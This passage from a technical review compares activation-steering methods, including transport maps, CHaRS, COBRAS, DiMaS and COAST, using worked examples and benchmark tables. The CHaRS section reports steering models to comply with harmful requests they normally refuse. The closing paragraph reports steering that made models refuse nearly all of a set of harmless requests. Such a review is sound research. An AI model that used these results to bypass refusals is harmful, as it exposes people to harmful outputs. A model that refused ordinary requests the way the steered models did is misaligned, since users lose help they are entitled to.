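Perplexity should rise somewhat, since a model steered towards football should be worse at predicting encyclopaedia articles about other subjects. The loss of 8 to 13 points on MMLU is harder to explain this way. Full transport reduced MMLU accuracy more on Llama than on Gemma and induced the concept much less often, so on Llama it was both too weak and too damaging. Removing toxicity from the same models raised WikiText perplexity by less than two points, so the damage depends heavily on the task.

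### Fitting all layers together

This drawback may come partly from how the maps for different layers interact. Fitting the layers in order accounts for earlier edits, but it can't change an earlier map that causes problems in later layers. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains every slope and constant together. At each layer, the method sorts each coordinate's edited source values and natural target values, pairs them by rank, and adds up the squared differences. It then adjusts all the maps to reduce the total over all layers. With only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, this reduced Gemma 2 2B's toxicity by a factor of 5.5.

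In tests by Dixon and colleagues, inducing concepts did less damage when the maps were trained jointly than when they were fitted separately. On Llama 3.2 3B, the jointly trained maps induced the concept slightly more often (29% compared with 25%), and MMLU accuracy was higher (49.7% compared with 43.1%). On Gemma, joint training also preserved more accuracy, but the concept appeared in 54% of sentences, compared with 71% for separate fitting. The smaller accuracy loss on Gemma may simply reflect a weaker edit.

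Joint training still compares the coordinates one at a time. In the earlier example with a target correlation of 0.9, the loss at the edited layer would be zero even though 35% of the edited states were extreme. The error might appear in the loss at a later layer, because that layer's coordinates combine those of the edited layer, but only if the wrong correlation changes the distribution of at least one of the later layer's coordinates.

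### SAKE and the full-covariance map

*SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) used the full-covariance map to change facts that a language model had learned. An edit that replaces the name of the US president, for example, should change the model's answer however the question is worded, and should also change related answers, such as the name of the president's son.

SAKE represents the fact with many prompts, typically 100 paraphrases written by another language model, plus prompts about its consequences where the test requires them. The source states come from prompts that lead the model to the old answer. For the target states, SAKE puts an instruction and a sentence with the new answer before the same prompts, so that the unedited model gives the new answer. It takes the final hidden state of the last token for each prompt, estimates the mean and covariance of each set of states,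 and uses them to compute T.

SAKE applies the map to a new prompt's representation only if its distance from the centre of the source prompts is below a threshold. This prevents the map from changing prompts about unrelated facts. Raising the threshold makes the edit cover more paraphrases but also more prompts that should stay unchanged.

Scialanga and colleagues compared the map with a mean shift on GPT-2 XL (2019) and Llama 2 7B (2023), using the same prompts and threshold for both methods.

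| Test | GPT-2 XL, mean shift | GPT-2 XL, full covariance | Llama 2 7B, mean shift | Llama 2 7B, full covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 85.1% | 97.0% | 91.1% | 97.7% |
| Paraphrases | 35.5% | 84.9% | 40.7% | 82.0% |
| Consequences, first type | 47.9% | 50.0% | 20.8% | 44.3% |
| Consequences, second type | 32.1% | 33.3% | 20.6% | 27.6% |
| Other names for the subject | 52.7% | 54.6% | 50.2% | 53.3% |

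The gains on paraphrases are far larger than any difference between the two maps in Activation Transport, probably because a mean shift preserves all the variation between phrasings. Paraphrases that start further from the new answer than others are still further away by the same amount after the shift, as the state at −2 was in the first example. A map that also matches the spread of a narrower target brings them closer together. This suits a factual edit, because every phrasing should lead to the same answer, but there is less reason to expect it to help with toxicity, where the non-toxic continuations should remain varied.

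In this comparison, Scialanga and colleagues used the mean shift only at its full length, μ_t − μ_s, although it worked best at about 2.5 times that length in the concept experiment. A longer shift might have reached more of the paraphrases. They also didn't test a coordinate-wise affine map, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from correlations and how much from the spread of individual coordinates.

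SAKE is also poor evidence about whether unnatural states disrupt later layers, because it edits the final hidden state. After that edit, the model applies only a linear output head, which turns the state into scores for the next token, with no further attention or feed-forward modules to disrupt. The gain must come from placing the states where the head gives the new answer.

In practice, the map uses the full covariance only partly. The estimated covariance matrices are singular because there are far fewer samples than the 4096 dimensions of Llama 2 7B, so Scialanga and colleagues add a constant to the variances (0.01 for GPT-2 XL and 0.5 for Llama 2). The source and target then have the same variance in any direction where neither sample varies, and the map only shifts the mean in those directions. The map preserves Mahalanobis distance exactly for these adjusted matrices, but not for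 the true distributions.

Even perfectly estimated covariances wouldn't capture the shape of the target distribution. If the target states form two separate clusters and the source states form one, an affine map can only shift and stretch that one cluster, leaving many states in the gap between the target clusters. Cluster-wise and curved transport address this by moving different states differently.

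## What if one affine map cannot describe the target distribution?

A single affine map can't split one cloud of hidden states into two clusters. Three methods from 2026 replace it with more flexible maps. Each improved on simpler edits in most of its tests. Their developers inferred from the better outputs that the edited states matched the target distribution more closely, but they didn't measure the match.

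### States stranded between clusters

Suppose the source distribution is N(0, 1) and the target states form two equally sized clusters, N(2, 0.5²) and N(8, 0.5²). The target as a whole has mean 5 and standard deviation 3.04. A mean shift adds 5 to every state, and the affine map that matches the target's mean and standard deviation is T(a) = 5 + 3.04a. Both send a source state at 0 to 5, which is six cluster standard deviations from the centre of either cluster.

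In this illustrative calculation, 87% of states edited with the mean shift and 52% of those edited with the affine map are more than three cluster standard deviations from both centres, compared with 0.3% of natural target states.

The quantile map matches this target perfectly by sending the lower half of the source to the lower cluster and the upper half to the upper one. But it sends a state at −0.01 to 3.2 and a state at 0.01 to 6.8. When one cloud has to become two clusters, any continuous map must send some states into the gap, so a map that avoids the gap must separate states that were almost identical.

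### Matching clusters with clusters

Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, describe a method called CHaRS that models the source and the target as mixtures of Gaussians. The k-means algorithm first divides each set of states into K clusters. Let aᵢ be the centre of source cluster i and bⱼ the centre of target cluster j. A coupling P then specifies what share of all states, Pᵢⱼ, goes from cluster i to cluster j. The method chooses the coupling that minimises

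Σ Pᵢⱼ‖aᵢ − bⱼ‖² + ε Σ Pᵢⱼ ln Pᵢⱼ

The shares leaving each source cluster or arriving at each target cluster must add up to that cluster's size. The first term favours short moves, and the second spreads each source cluster over several target clusters, more widely when ε is larger. The Sinkhorn algorithm solves the problem by starting from the matrix exp(−‖aᵢ − bⱼ‖²/ε) and alternately rescaling its rows and columns until they sum to the cluster sizes.

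The edit for a new state z is a weighted average of the shifts between cluster centres:

z′ = z + α Σ Pᵢⱼ k(z, aᵢ)(bⱼ − aᵢ) / Σ Pᵢⱼ k(z, aᵢ), where k(z, aᵢ) = exp(−‖z − aᵢ‖²/2σ²)

A shift gets more weight if its source centre is near z and the coupling sends many states from its source cluster to its target cluster. With one source cluster and one target cluster, the formula reduces to the ordinary mean shift.

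Averaging the shifts can put states back in the gap. In the example above, k-means splits the source at 0, which gives centres at −0.80 and 0.80 and shifts of 2.80 and 7.20. A state at 0 is equally close to both centres, so it moves by the average shift, 5, and lands in the middle of the gap. Abdullaev and colleagues set the width σ from the median squared distance between z and the source centres. If σ² equals that median, the map puts 41% of states in the gap. Using only the nearest centre's shift would put 2% there, but would move similar states on either side of 0 apart.

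Using more clusters spreads the weight across more shifts. If z is at the centre of one of 15 equally large source clusters, and the other centres are all equally far away, its own cluster's shift gets only 10.5% of the weight. The edit is then similar to a mean shift.

Abdullaev and colleagues compared CHaRS with Activation Transport's affine map on toxicity in three models from 2024, fitting both methods layer by layer.

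| Model | Edit | Toxic, by judge | Perplexity on Wikipedia | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 10.8% | 14.40 | 53.0% |
| | Affine map | 4.6% | 14.62 | 51.8% |
| | CHaRS | 3.6% | 15.06 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 14.6% | 9.17 | 65.5% |
| | Affine map | 7.7% | 9.32 | 64.6% |
| | CHaRS | 4.8% | 9.85 | 64.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 10.3% | 10.13 | 74.3% |
| | Affine map | 6.1% | 10.36 | 73.7% |
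| | CHaRS | 5.0% | 10.61 | 73.4% |

CHaRS removed more toxicity in every model, although the difference on Gemma is within the variation between runs. Abdullaev and colleagues conclude that general language ability did not decline, but perplexity was slightly higher and MMLU accuracy slightly lower than with the affine map in every case. Some of the gain may therefore come from a stronger edit.

Another test isolates the effect of clustering better. It used either one mean shift or CHaRS to steer seven models from 2024 to comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. Of 104 test prompts, CHaRS succeeded on one to seven more than the mean shift, depending on the model. But success did not rise steadily with K, and the reported result for Qwen 2.5 3B is the highest from a sweep over K, so selection may account for part of the gain.

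The coupling between source and target clusters mattered more. With five clusters on Qwen 2.5 7B, the success rate was 95% with the transport coupling, 77% when clusters were matched to their nearest neighbours, and 42% when every source cluster was spread over all targets. The plain mean shift, which uses no clusters, reached 91%, higher than either alternative to the transport coupling.

CHaRS also changed the style of images from the diffusion model FLUX.1. In paired comparisons of how well images matched the target style, 44 participants preferred CHaRS to the affine map 79% of the time for a sketch style and 54% of the time for a cyberpunk style.

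All these results are about outputs. The paper also plots natural hidden states coloured by cluster, but k-means produces K clusters even from a single cloud, so the colours don't show that there are gaps to avoid.

### A bridge on a sphere

Dalili and colleagues let every example influence the edit instead of using clusters. Their method, COBRAS, scales hidden states to length 1, which places them on a sphere, and restores each state's original length after the edit.

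The method starts from a Schrödinger bridge. Imagine points wandering at random over the sphere, and let Q be the distribution of their paths. The bridge is the path distribution P closest to Q among those that start at the undesired states' distribution p₋ and finish at the desired states' distribution p₊:

minimise KL(P‖Q), subject to P₀ = p₋ and P₁ = p₊

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. Once the two ends of a path are fixed, the best route between them is the one that the random motion would take anyway. Only the pairing of starts with ends remains to be chosen. For undesired examples hⱼ⁻ and desired examples hᵢ⁺, the solution has the form

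Pⱼᵢ = φⱼ ψᵢ Qⱼᵢ, where Qⱼᵢ is proportional to exp(−d(hⱼ⁻, hᵢ⁺)²/2ε)

Here d is the angle between two states. The Sinkhorn algorithm adjusts the factors φ and ψ, called Schrödinger potentials, until every example has the right total. The calculation is like CHaRS's coupling, but uses individual examples instead of cluster centres.

A new state x won't coincide with any stored example, so COBRAS uses the potentials to build a steering field, which assigns a direction of movement to every point on the sphere:

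v(x) = Σ wᵢ⁺ logₓ(hᵢ⁺) − Σ wⱼ⁻ logₓ(hⱼ⁻)

The term logₓ(h) is an arrow that starts at x and points along the sphere towards h. Its length is the angle between x and h. A desired example gets a large weight wᵢ⁺ if it is near x and the bridge links it strongly to undesired examples near x. The weights wⱼ⁻ for undesired examples follow the same rule with the roles reversed. The first sum pulls the state towards desired examples, and the second pushes it away from undesired ones.

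COBRAS moves the state in several equal steps, typically ten, and recalculates the direction after each. Together, the steps turn the state by an angle of T·s·g·θ, where θ is the angle between the original state and the difference of class means, T is the chosen strength, and g is the gate described below. The factor s = 1/(1 + exp(2κ cos θ)), with κ a positive constant, reduces the turn for states that already point in the desired direction. A state at right angles to the difference of means has s = 0.5, so with T = 0.65 and g = 1 it turns by about 29°.

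The edit therefore doesn't move states all the way across the bridge. Dalili and colleagues prove that, as ε grows, the field approaches the gradient of log(p₊/p₋). Following this gradient moves a state to where desired states are much more common than undesired ones, but both may be rare there. If p₊ were N(4, 1) and p₋ were N(0, 1), the log ratio would be 4x − 8, which keeps rising after x passes 4, the mean of p₊. Only the limit on total movement would stop the state from overshooting.

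The COBRAS experiments cover four models from 2023 and 2024, and the table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. ODESteer, another 2026 method, also takes several steps through a learned field, but in ordinary space instead of on a sphere.

| Edit | Truthful and informative answers | Helpfulness, wins over unedited model | Toxicity score | Perplexity in toxicity test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 50.0% | 0.218 | 18.6 |
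| Mean shift | 61.0% | 50.9% | 0.152 | 19.6 |
| Coordinate-wise affine map | 51.0% | 52.5% | 0.199 | 18.5 |
| Full-covariance affine map | 52.8% | 54.9% | 0.198 | 18.7 |
| Spherical Steering | 63.5% | 52.3% | 0.123 | 23.0 |
| ODESteer | 62.5% | 56.3% | 0.124 | 19.8 |
| COBRAS | 68.1% | 59.7% | 0.107 | 20.1 |

COBRAS had the best average on the main measures for all four models, except for toxicity on Falcon-7B. There, the mean shift reduced toxicity further but raised perplexity to 76, compared with 15 for COBRAS. On Llama, COBRAS raised the truthfulness score, but the share of informative answers fell from 97.6% to 84.9%.

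The two affine maps match more of the target distribution than a mean shift does, but on Llama the mean shift did better on both truthfulness and toxicity. Task scores are therefore a poor substitute for measuring how far edited states are from the target distribution, and Dalili and colleagues didn't measure that distance.

### Leaving unfamiliar prompts alone

The support gate uses the familiarity score described earlier, which combines a prompt's closeness to desired and undesired examples. Let r be the share of reference prompts that are more familiar than the new one, and let p be a chosen cutoff. The gate multiplies the size of the turn by

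g = min(1, (1 − r)/(1 − p))

With p = 0.8, a prompt at r = 0.9 gets half the usual turn, and a prompt less familiar than every reference prompt gets none. COBRAS calculates g at the last prompt token and uses the same value for the whole reply.

Dalili and colleagues also built a simpler gate that works with other edits. It reduces the edit according to the distance to the 32nd-nearest undesired example. They fitted four methods to TruthfulQA on Llama 3.1 8B, then tested the edited model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Unedited, the model scored 43.0% on TruthfulQA and 48.7% on GSM8K.

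| Edit | TruthfulQA, no gate | TruthfulQA, simple gate | GSM8K, no gate | GSM8K, simple gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | 61.0% | 58.6% | 15.8% | 48.9% |
| ODESteer | 62.5% | 58.2% | 20.4% | 49.5% |
| Spherical Steering | 63.5% | 61.7% | 1.0% | 47.3% |
| COBRAS | 68.1% | 63.6% | 1.3% | 47.7% |

Without a gate, COBRAS scored 68.1% on TruthfulQA but almost eliminated the model's ability to solve maths problems. With its support gate at p = 0.8, it scored 64.8% on TruthfulQA and 48.6% on maths problems.

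The gate protected maths by switching the edit almost entirely off. At p = 0.7, an average of 7% of the turn remained on GSM8K and none on MMLU. These prompts are easy to recognise because their format differs from TruthfulQA's. Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, used the same instruction as TruthfulQA, and half the turn remained on it. Raising p from 0.6 to 0.9 increased the TruthfulQA score from 62.1% to 66.3% but lowered Natural Questions accuracy from 66.9% to 60.3%.

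### Transport between fast and slow movements

*DiMaS* (Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues, 2026) applies transport to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. In the two models studied, SmolVLA and π0.5, a component called the action expert starts from random noise and refines it into a movement over ten steps. DiMaS edits the action expert's hidden states in one late layer at every step.

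The concept is a measured quantity, such as the speed of the robot's gripper. To make the robot slower, the method takes the fastest quarter of movements as the source and the slowest quarter as the target, and leaves out the middle half. It then uses Sinkhorn to find a transport plan between the two samples of hidden states. For a new state z, DiMaS finds the nearest stored source state, N(z), looks up where the plan sends it, T(N(z)), and moves z part of the way there:

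z′ = (1 − α)z + αT(N(z))

A linear classifier first checks whether z already shows the target behaviour and, if so, leaves it unchanged.

At α = 1, the edited state keeps nothing of z except which stored state was nearest. It may be natural for the target speed but has lost details of the current scene. In simulated tasks, success fell gradually as α rose to 0.5 and more sharply at 0.7 and 1. Khayatan and colleagues therefore used α = 0.5, deliberately stopping short of the target distribution. Larger values also changed the speed more, which may have caused some of the failures.

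DiMaS changed the robot's speed in the intended direction in both models and changed vertical movement in π0.5. On a set of longer tasks, slowing the robot reduced the success rate from 96% to 90%. Limiting vertical movement reduced success more because the gripper sometimes stayed too low to lift an object into a basket. Slowing the robot also worked on tasks outside the fitting sample, but the effect was weaker on the most varied set. Speeding it up was less reliable.

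A mean shift, edits along a regression direction, and written instructions such as "Do this slowly" gave inconsistent results, sometimes changing speed the same way whether the aim was to raise or lower it. But Khayatan and colleagues applied the mean shift only to the vision-language part of the model, where a linear classifier separated fast from slow states with at most 87% accuracy, compared with nearly 100% in the action expert. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a mean shift in the action expert would have worked as well as DiMaS.

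They did plot where linear edits put the hidden states, using two principal components. Fast states moved along the classifier's direction missed the slow states at every step size they tried. A mean shift might have come closer, because the classifier's direction is not the difference of class means. They gave no corresponding plot or distance for the states DiMaS produced.

### The costs of a more flexible map

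Dividing the data into clusters makes every estimate noisier. The CHaRS refusal experiment used 416 source prompts and 512 target prompts, so 15 clusters would average about 28 source prompts and 34 target prompts each. As an illustration, suppose hidden states have 4096 independent coordinates with standard deviation 1. The random error would typically have a length of about 4 for a single mean shift and about 16 for a shift between two clusters. CHaRS's broad averaging reduces this noise, but it also makes the edit more like a single mean shift.

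Covariances need even more data. CHaRS assumes that matched clusters have equal covariances, so each shift moves a cluster without reshaping it. When Abdullaev and colleagues gave each cluster its own variance for every coordinate, the results did not improve, possibly because they had too few samples. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) instead fit a single transport map to the first 512 principal components. This was more stable than using the full space in preliminary tests on editing facts, but the map can't match the target in the directions it leaves out.

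A flexible map can also learn differences unrelated to the concept. A robot usually slows down to grasp or place an object, so DiMaS's slow and fast examples probably come from different stages of a task. Moving a state towards the slow examples could then make it resemble grasping as well as slow movement.

The choice of reference examples matters for gates too. The simple gate measured typical distances between states from questions with answers, but COBRAS applied the gate to states from prompts alone. Distances for both TruthfulQA and GSM8K prompts were therefore near the top of the reference range. Raising the gate's threshold from the 98th to the 99.5th percentile cut GSM8K accuracy from 47.5% to 11.6%. The support gate takes its reference scores from prompts, and accuracy changed more gradually as its cutoff varied.

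CHaRS's weights always add up to 1, so even a state far from all the examples gets a full edit, close to an average of all the shifts. DiMaS moves such a state towards the destination of the nearest stored example, however far away that example is. Its classifier may not prevent this, because a linear classifier can assign an unfamiliar state to the source class with high confidence. Of the three methods' safeguards, only COBRAS's support gate is designed to detect unfamiliar prompts, but it doesn't check where the edit puts the state.

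Fitting and running these maps also takes more computing time than adding a vector. With about 3,500 examples on each side, DiMaS took 85 minutes to fit its maps for one set of tasks, although each edit then took less than a millisecond. COBRAS increased text generation time by 32%. Using a quarter of the examples and two steps reduced the increase to 7%, but lowered the TruthfulQA score by 1.8 points.

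## What is given up by staying within the distribution?

Staying within the distribution makes it harder to change one concept alone. When two concepts usually occur together, keeping the state natural while changing one usually means changing the other too. An editor who changes only one may have to accept an unusual state. Which option is better depends on the purpose of the edit.

### Three ways to change one of two correlated concepts

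Koh and colleagues use the example of arthritis and swelling, which tend to occur together. Suppose that in the earlier two-dimensional example, the first coordinate represents arthritis and the second represents swelling. Each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The state starts at (−1.5, −1.5), and the editor wants to raise arthritis by 3. The change is δ = (3, x), where x is the change in swelling.

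An isolated edit sets x = 0. This is the original edit, which ends at (1.5, −1.5) with a Mahalanobis distance of 6.7.

A covariance-following edit makes the change that is smallest when measured in Mahalanobis terms. It minimises

δᵀΣ⁻¹δ = 9 + (x − 2.7)²/0.19

The minimum is at x = 2.7, so the state moves to (1.5, 1.2). To see what happens to its distance from the mean, write that distance as

D² = z₁² + (z₂ − 0.9z₁)²/0.19

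The edit leaves z₁² at 2.25 and z₂ − 0.9z₁ at −0.15, so the distance stays at 1.5.

A covariance-avoiding edit minimises change weighted by the covariance itself:

δᵀΣδ = 9 + 5.4x + x²

The minimum is at x = −2.7, which moves the state to (1.5, −4.2), at a distance of 12.8. This objective penalizes changes in directions where natural states vary a lot, so the edit mostly changes the state in directions where they vary little. This limits the effect on any later neuron that depends on the high-variance directions, such as one that adds the two coordinates.

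| Edit | Edited state | Change in swelling | Change in the sum | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance-following | (1.5, 1.2) | +2.7 | +5.7 | 1.5 |
| Isolated | (1.5, −1.5) | 0 | +3 | 6.7 |
| Covariance-avoiding | (1.5, −4.2) | −2.7 | +0.3 | 12.8 |

To move a hidden state by t along any concept direction s, the covariance-following edit adds δ = tΣs/(sᵀΣs). The covariance-avoiding edit uses the same formula with Σ⁻¹ in place of Σ.

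A compromise is possible, but the edit has to raise swelling by at least 1.7 to end inside the region that contains 99% of natural states. The conflict is milder when the correlation is weaker. With a correlation of 0.5, the isolated edit would end at a distance of 3.0, just inside that region.

Ordinary steering often follows the covariance unintentionally. If researchers sort examples by arthritis alone, average swelling differs between the groups by 0.9 times as much as average arthritis, so a mean shift moves states along (1, 0.9). An ideal linear probe for arthritis would ignore swelling, and the minimal edit along its direction would change arthritis without changing swelling. Using matched pairs that differ only in arthritis would also remove swelling from the mean difference. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) instead looks for directions in which the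 target concept's hidden states are large and those of other concepts are close to zero.

### Treating a correction as evidence

Koh and colleagues stress that an intervention changes a model's prediction of a concept, not the concept in reality. But when a doctor corrects a model's arthritis score, the correction is evidence about the patient, because a model that missed the arthritis probably underestimated the swelling too. This is the best argument for following the covariance, but it doesn't apply to a hypothetical question, such as how the diagnosis would change if the arthritis were worse and everything else stayed the same, because the question provides no evidence about swelling.

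Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a classifier that updates its concepts in this way. In their example, a user tells the model that a bird's main colour is yellow. An ordinary concept bottleneck model changes only that concept. The stochastic version also raises the probability that the crown is yellow, which makes the correct answer, yellow warbler, even more likely.

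For each input, the model predicts a mean logit for every concept and a covariance matrix that describes how the logits vary together. When a user corrects concept i, the mean logit of another concept j changes by

shift in j = (covariance of i and j / variance of i) × shift in i

This is the covariance-following edit. With the example's numbers, a shift of 3 in arthritis moves swelling by 2.7. However, the covariance here describes the model's uncertainty about one image, not the spread of states across all images. It can therefore differ between inputs, although Vandenhirtz and colleagues also tried a single matrix for the whole dataset.

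The shift in concept i needs a limit, or one correction could override everything the model had inferred about the other concepts. Koh and colleagues' percentile rule can also shift logits the wrong way. If the predicted logit is already 2 and the 95th percentile is 1.64, confirming the concept lowers its logit and shifts the correlated concepts the wrong way too. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead choose the shift that makes the user's values most probable among those that go in the right direction and stay inside a 99% confidence region. For one concept, the region extends 2.58 standard deviations from the prediction.

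Suppose the logits for arthritis and swelling both start at −1.5, with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Confirming arthritis raises its logit to 1.08 and the mean logit for swelling to 0.82, which corresponds to a rise in the probability of swelling from 18% to 69%. The final classifier receives arthritis as exactly 1, so the limit on its logit affects only the other concepts.

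Vandenhirtz and colleagues tested the method on artificial data, bird photographs and small images of everyday objects. Before any corrections, it identified the species correctly in 69.9% of the bird photographs, compared with 67.7% for an ordinary concept bottleneck model. When user corrections were simulated from the true labels, its accuracy rose faster than the ordinary model's, especially over the first few corrections. The confidence region worked better than the percentile rule. Predicting a covariance matrix for each image worked better than using a fixed one on the photographs, but slightly worse on the artificial data, where the true covariance was constant.

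*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes an earlier policy for choosing which concept to correct next. The policy halved the prediction error after 12 corrections on average, compared with 43 in random order. Passing each correction on to related concepts should reduce the number further, which would save the user work.

### When the true combination is rare

The same update can introduce an error when the patient is unusual. In the example, 14% of natural states with above-average arthritis have below-average swelling. If the doctor is correcting the record of one of these patients, the model's original estimate of swelling may have been right, and following the covariance would then replace it with a wrong one. A doctor's corrections may also be most valuable in unusual cases, because the model was trained on few examples like them.

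The doctor can also correct swelling. The stochastic model then passes both of her values to the classifier unchanged, however rare the combination. But it still adjusts the remaining concepts according to the covariance, and a pair of corrections that goes against a strong correlation can change them a lot.

Suppose both logits start at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a third concept has a correlation of 0.9 with arthritis and 0.7 with swelling. If the two corrections moved arthritis up by 3 and swelling down by 3, the third concept would move by 6 standard deviations. The confidence region prevents this by limiting each shift to 0.68, so the third concept moves by 1.4. If the doctor had confirmed both arthritis and swelling, the region would have allowed a shift of 2.96 in each. (These figures are illustrative.)

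The bird experiment can't show how well the method handles unusual individuals. Its labels give every bird of a species the same values for all 112 attributes, so the 11,788 photographs have at most 200 combinations of attributes, one per species. A warbler with an unusual crown would still have the label typical of its species, and following the correlations between attributes would count as correct.

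Another risk is that an edit that follows the covariance between concepts spreads a user's wrong correction to every correlated concept, while an isolated edit limits the mistake to one. Vandenhirtz and colleagues acknowledge that users make mistakes and that their method doesn't account for users' uncertainty.

### The case for changing one concept alone

Isolation matters most when someone wants to know what a concept does. If an edit raises both arthritis and swelling and the diagnosis changes, the experimenter can't tell which caused the change. Isolation also matters when a developer wants to change one behaviour of a deployed model and leave the rest alone.

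Steering a language model often has side effects. *SteeringSafety* (2025) applied five steering methods to three models and measured 990 effects on safety-related behaviours other than the target. Of these, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful effects also tended to be larger, and made up 84.3% of the sum of squared changes. These counts don't separate side effects that follow natural correlations from those caused by damage to the model. According to Taimeskhanov and colleagues, steering may not change the probability of concepts nearly at right angles to the steering vector, but it can change the probability of entangled concepts.

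Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, define isolation by the model's output. After "He is my", an edit from male to female should move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave the probability of "friend" unchanged. They studied the final hidden state z, where the model gives each token y a vector γ_y and a probability proportional to exp(z·γ_y). Let φ(z) be the average of the token vectors, weighted by their probabilities. Their method, dual steering, adds a multiple of the probe vector w to this average instead of to z, and then finds the state that produces the new average:

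φ(z′) = φ(z) + tw

Park and colleagues prove that a state must have this form if it reaches a given probe score while changing the next-token probabilities as little as possible, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original probabilities to the new ones. If the probabilities also split into separate factors for the concept and for everything else, the same state changes everything else as little as possible.

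For small edits, this divergence is about ½δᵀCδ, where C is the covariance of the token vectors under the model's current predictions. Dual steering is then a covariance-avoiding edit that uses C instead of Σ. The difference matters because C measures how much a change in the hidden state affects the output, while Σ measures how natural states are spread.

Park and colleagues steered Gemma 3 4B from base verbs towards third-person forms. Partway through, ordinary steering gave probability to unrelated tokens such as "to", while dual steering moved probability directly from "maintain" to "maintains". They also steered MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches images with text, from cat to dog. Ordinary steering briefly made a picture of a cat and a dog together the top result, while dual steering moved probability from a picture of a cat with a bicycle to one of a dog with a bicycle.

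Dual steering doesn't check whether the new hidden state is natural. As with SAKE, the missing check matters less at the final hidden state because little computation follows it.

### COAST

Earlier layers have no equally simple formula for how an edit affects the output. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) uses the statistics of hidden states instead. Its method, COAST, assumes that the model represents features as directions f, so an edit δ = z′ − z changes the reading of a feature by f·δ. The paper defines collateral damage as the average of (f·δ)² over features other than the target.

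Because nobody has a complete list of a model's features, they replace the feature directions with hidden states from ordinary text. For each place they edit, they take 100,000 tokens of web text, scale each hidden state to length 1, and average zzᵀ over them. The resulting matrix M is called the second moment. COAST then solves

minimise over z′: (z′ − z)ᵀM(z′ − z), subject to ‖z′‖ = ‖z‖ and an angular concept score of γ

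Spherical rotation satisfies the same constraints but does not change the direction of the rest of the state. COAST starts from the rotated state and changes that direction to reduce collateral damage, without altering the norm or the score. If M weights all directions equally, rotation is already the best solution. Nguyen and colleagues prove that following the gradient continuously from the rotated state leads to the global minimum, but in practice they take a single step.

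The COAST experiments used four models from 2024 and measured how often steering changed the models' refusal behaviour and how well the models did on six sets of 100 benchmark questions. The table gives averages over a range of steering strengths.

| Model | Steering success, rotation | Steering success, COAST | Accuracy, rotation | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
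| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |

The accuracy differences are at most 0.3 points, which could easily be chance with so few questions. COAST lowered perplexity by at most 0.11 and slowed generation by 0.9% to 4.0% compared with no steering.

Nguyen and colleagues report much larger gains for COAST over other methods, with accuracy up to 20% higher than plain addition at the same success rate, and success up to 30% higher than Angular Steering. But rotation did almost as well as COAST, so the weighting by M can't explain most of these gains. Angular Steering also used one direction throughout the model, while COAST used a separate direction for each place it edited.

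For Qwen 2.5 14B, the correlation between collateral damage and accuracy was below −0.9 on all six benchmarks. The data points came from different steering strengths, though, and stronger steering tends to increase any measure of the size of an edit. Nguyen and colleagues don't report whether edit size alone would have predicted accuracy equally well.

The edits were also limited in strength. Each token's target score was the chosen setting, between −1 and 1, multiplied by the absolute value of its original score. A state with a score of 0.1 could therefore end up only between −0.1 and 0.1, and rotating it within that range moves it by at most about a fifth of its length. The experiment didn't test edits as strong as the rotation to a score of 0.7 that Aparin and Gaintseva studied.

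### Can less collateral damage mean a less natural state?

COAST's objective and Mahalanobis distance can favour opposite choices. If natural states are centred on zero, COAST penalises changes more in directions where those states vary a lot, while Mahalanobis distance increases most in directions where they vary little. The covariance-avoiding edit to (1.5, −4.2) shows a similar conflict for a linear edit. COAST would not make this edit, because it fixes the norm and the angle, and the edit changes the norm. In two dimensions, those constraints leave at most two states to choose from.

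A third coordinate gives COAST a range of possible edits. Suppose this coordinate is independent of the others, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the state starts at (−1.5, −1.5, 2). The edit must move the first coordinate to 1.5 and preserve the norm. This illustrative calculation uses COAST's constraints and form of objective, but doesn't scale the reference states to length 1.

| State | Collateral damage | Mahalanobis distance |
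|---|---|---|
| Start: (−1.5, −1.5, 2) | 0 | 2.5 |
| Rotation: (1.5, −1.5, 2) | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| After one COAST step: (1.5, −1.98, 1.52) | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| Least collateral damage: (1.5, −2.26, 1.07) | 6.3 | 8.5 |
| A more natural alternative: (1.5, 1.5, 2) | 34.2 | 2.5 |

All four edited states have the same norm and concept score. Reducing collateral damage moves the state further from the natural distribution than rotation does, even though another state that meets the constraints is as natural as the original.

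Real hidden states may behave differently because their average is often far from zero. The second moment includes that average, while the covariance doesn't. If one coordinate has mean 10 and standard deviation 1, its second moment is 101, so COAST heavily penalizes changes to it. A change of 5 would also be unnatural, at five standard deviations, so COAST's objective and Mahalanobis distance agree here. Nguyen and colleagues didn't report how far COAST's edited states were from natural ones, so we don't know which effect dominates in their models.

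M also may not identify the changes that do the most harm. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) found that, in a Qwen model run on 2,000 passages of text, the directions in which natural states vary most differ from those to which the output is most sensitive. Steering only along the sensitive directions made two models refuse 95% to 97% of harmless requests that superficially resembled unsafe ones. COAST could penalize a change in such a direction only lightly if natural states rarely vary along it.

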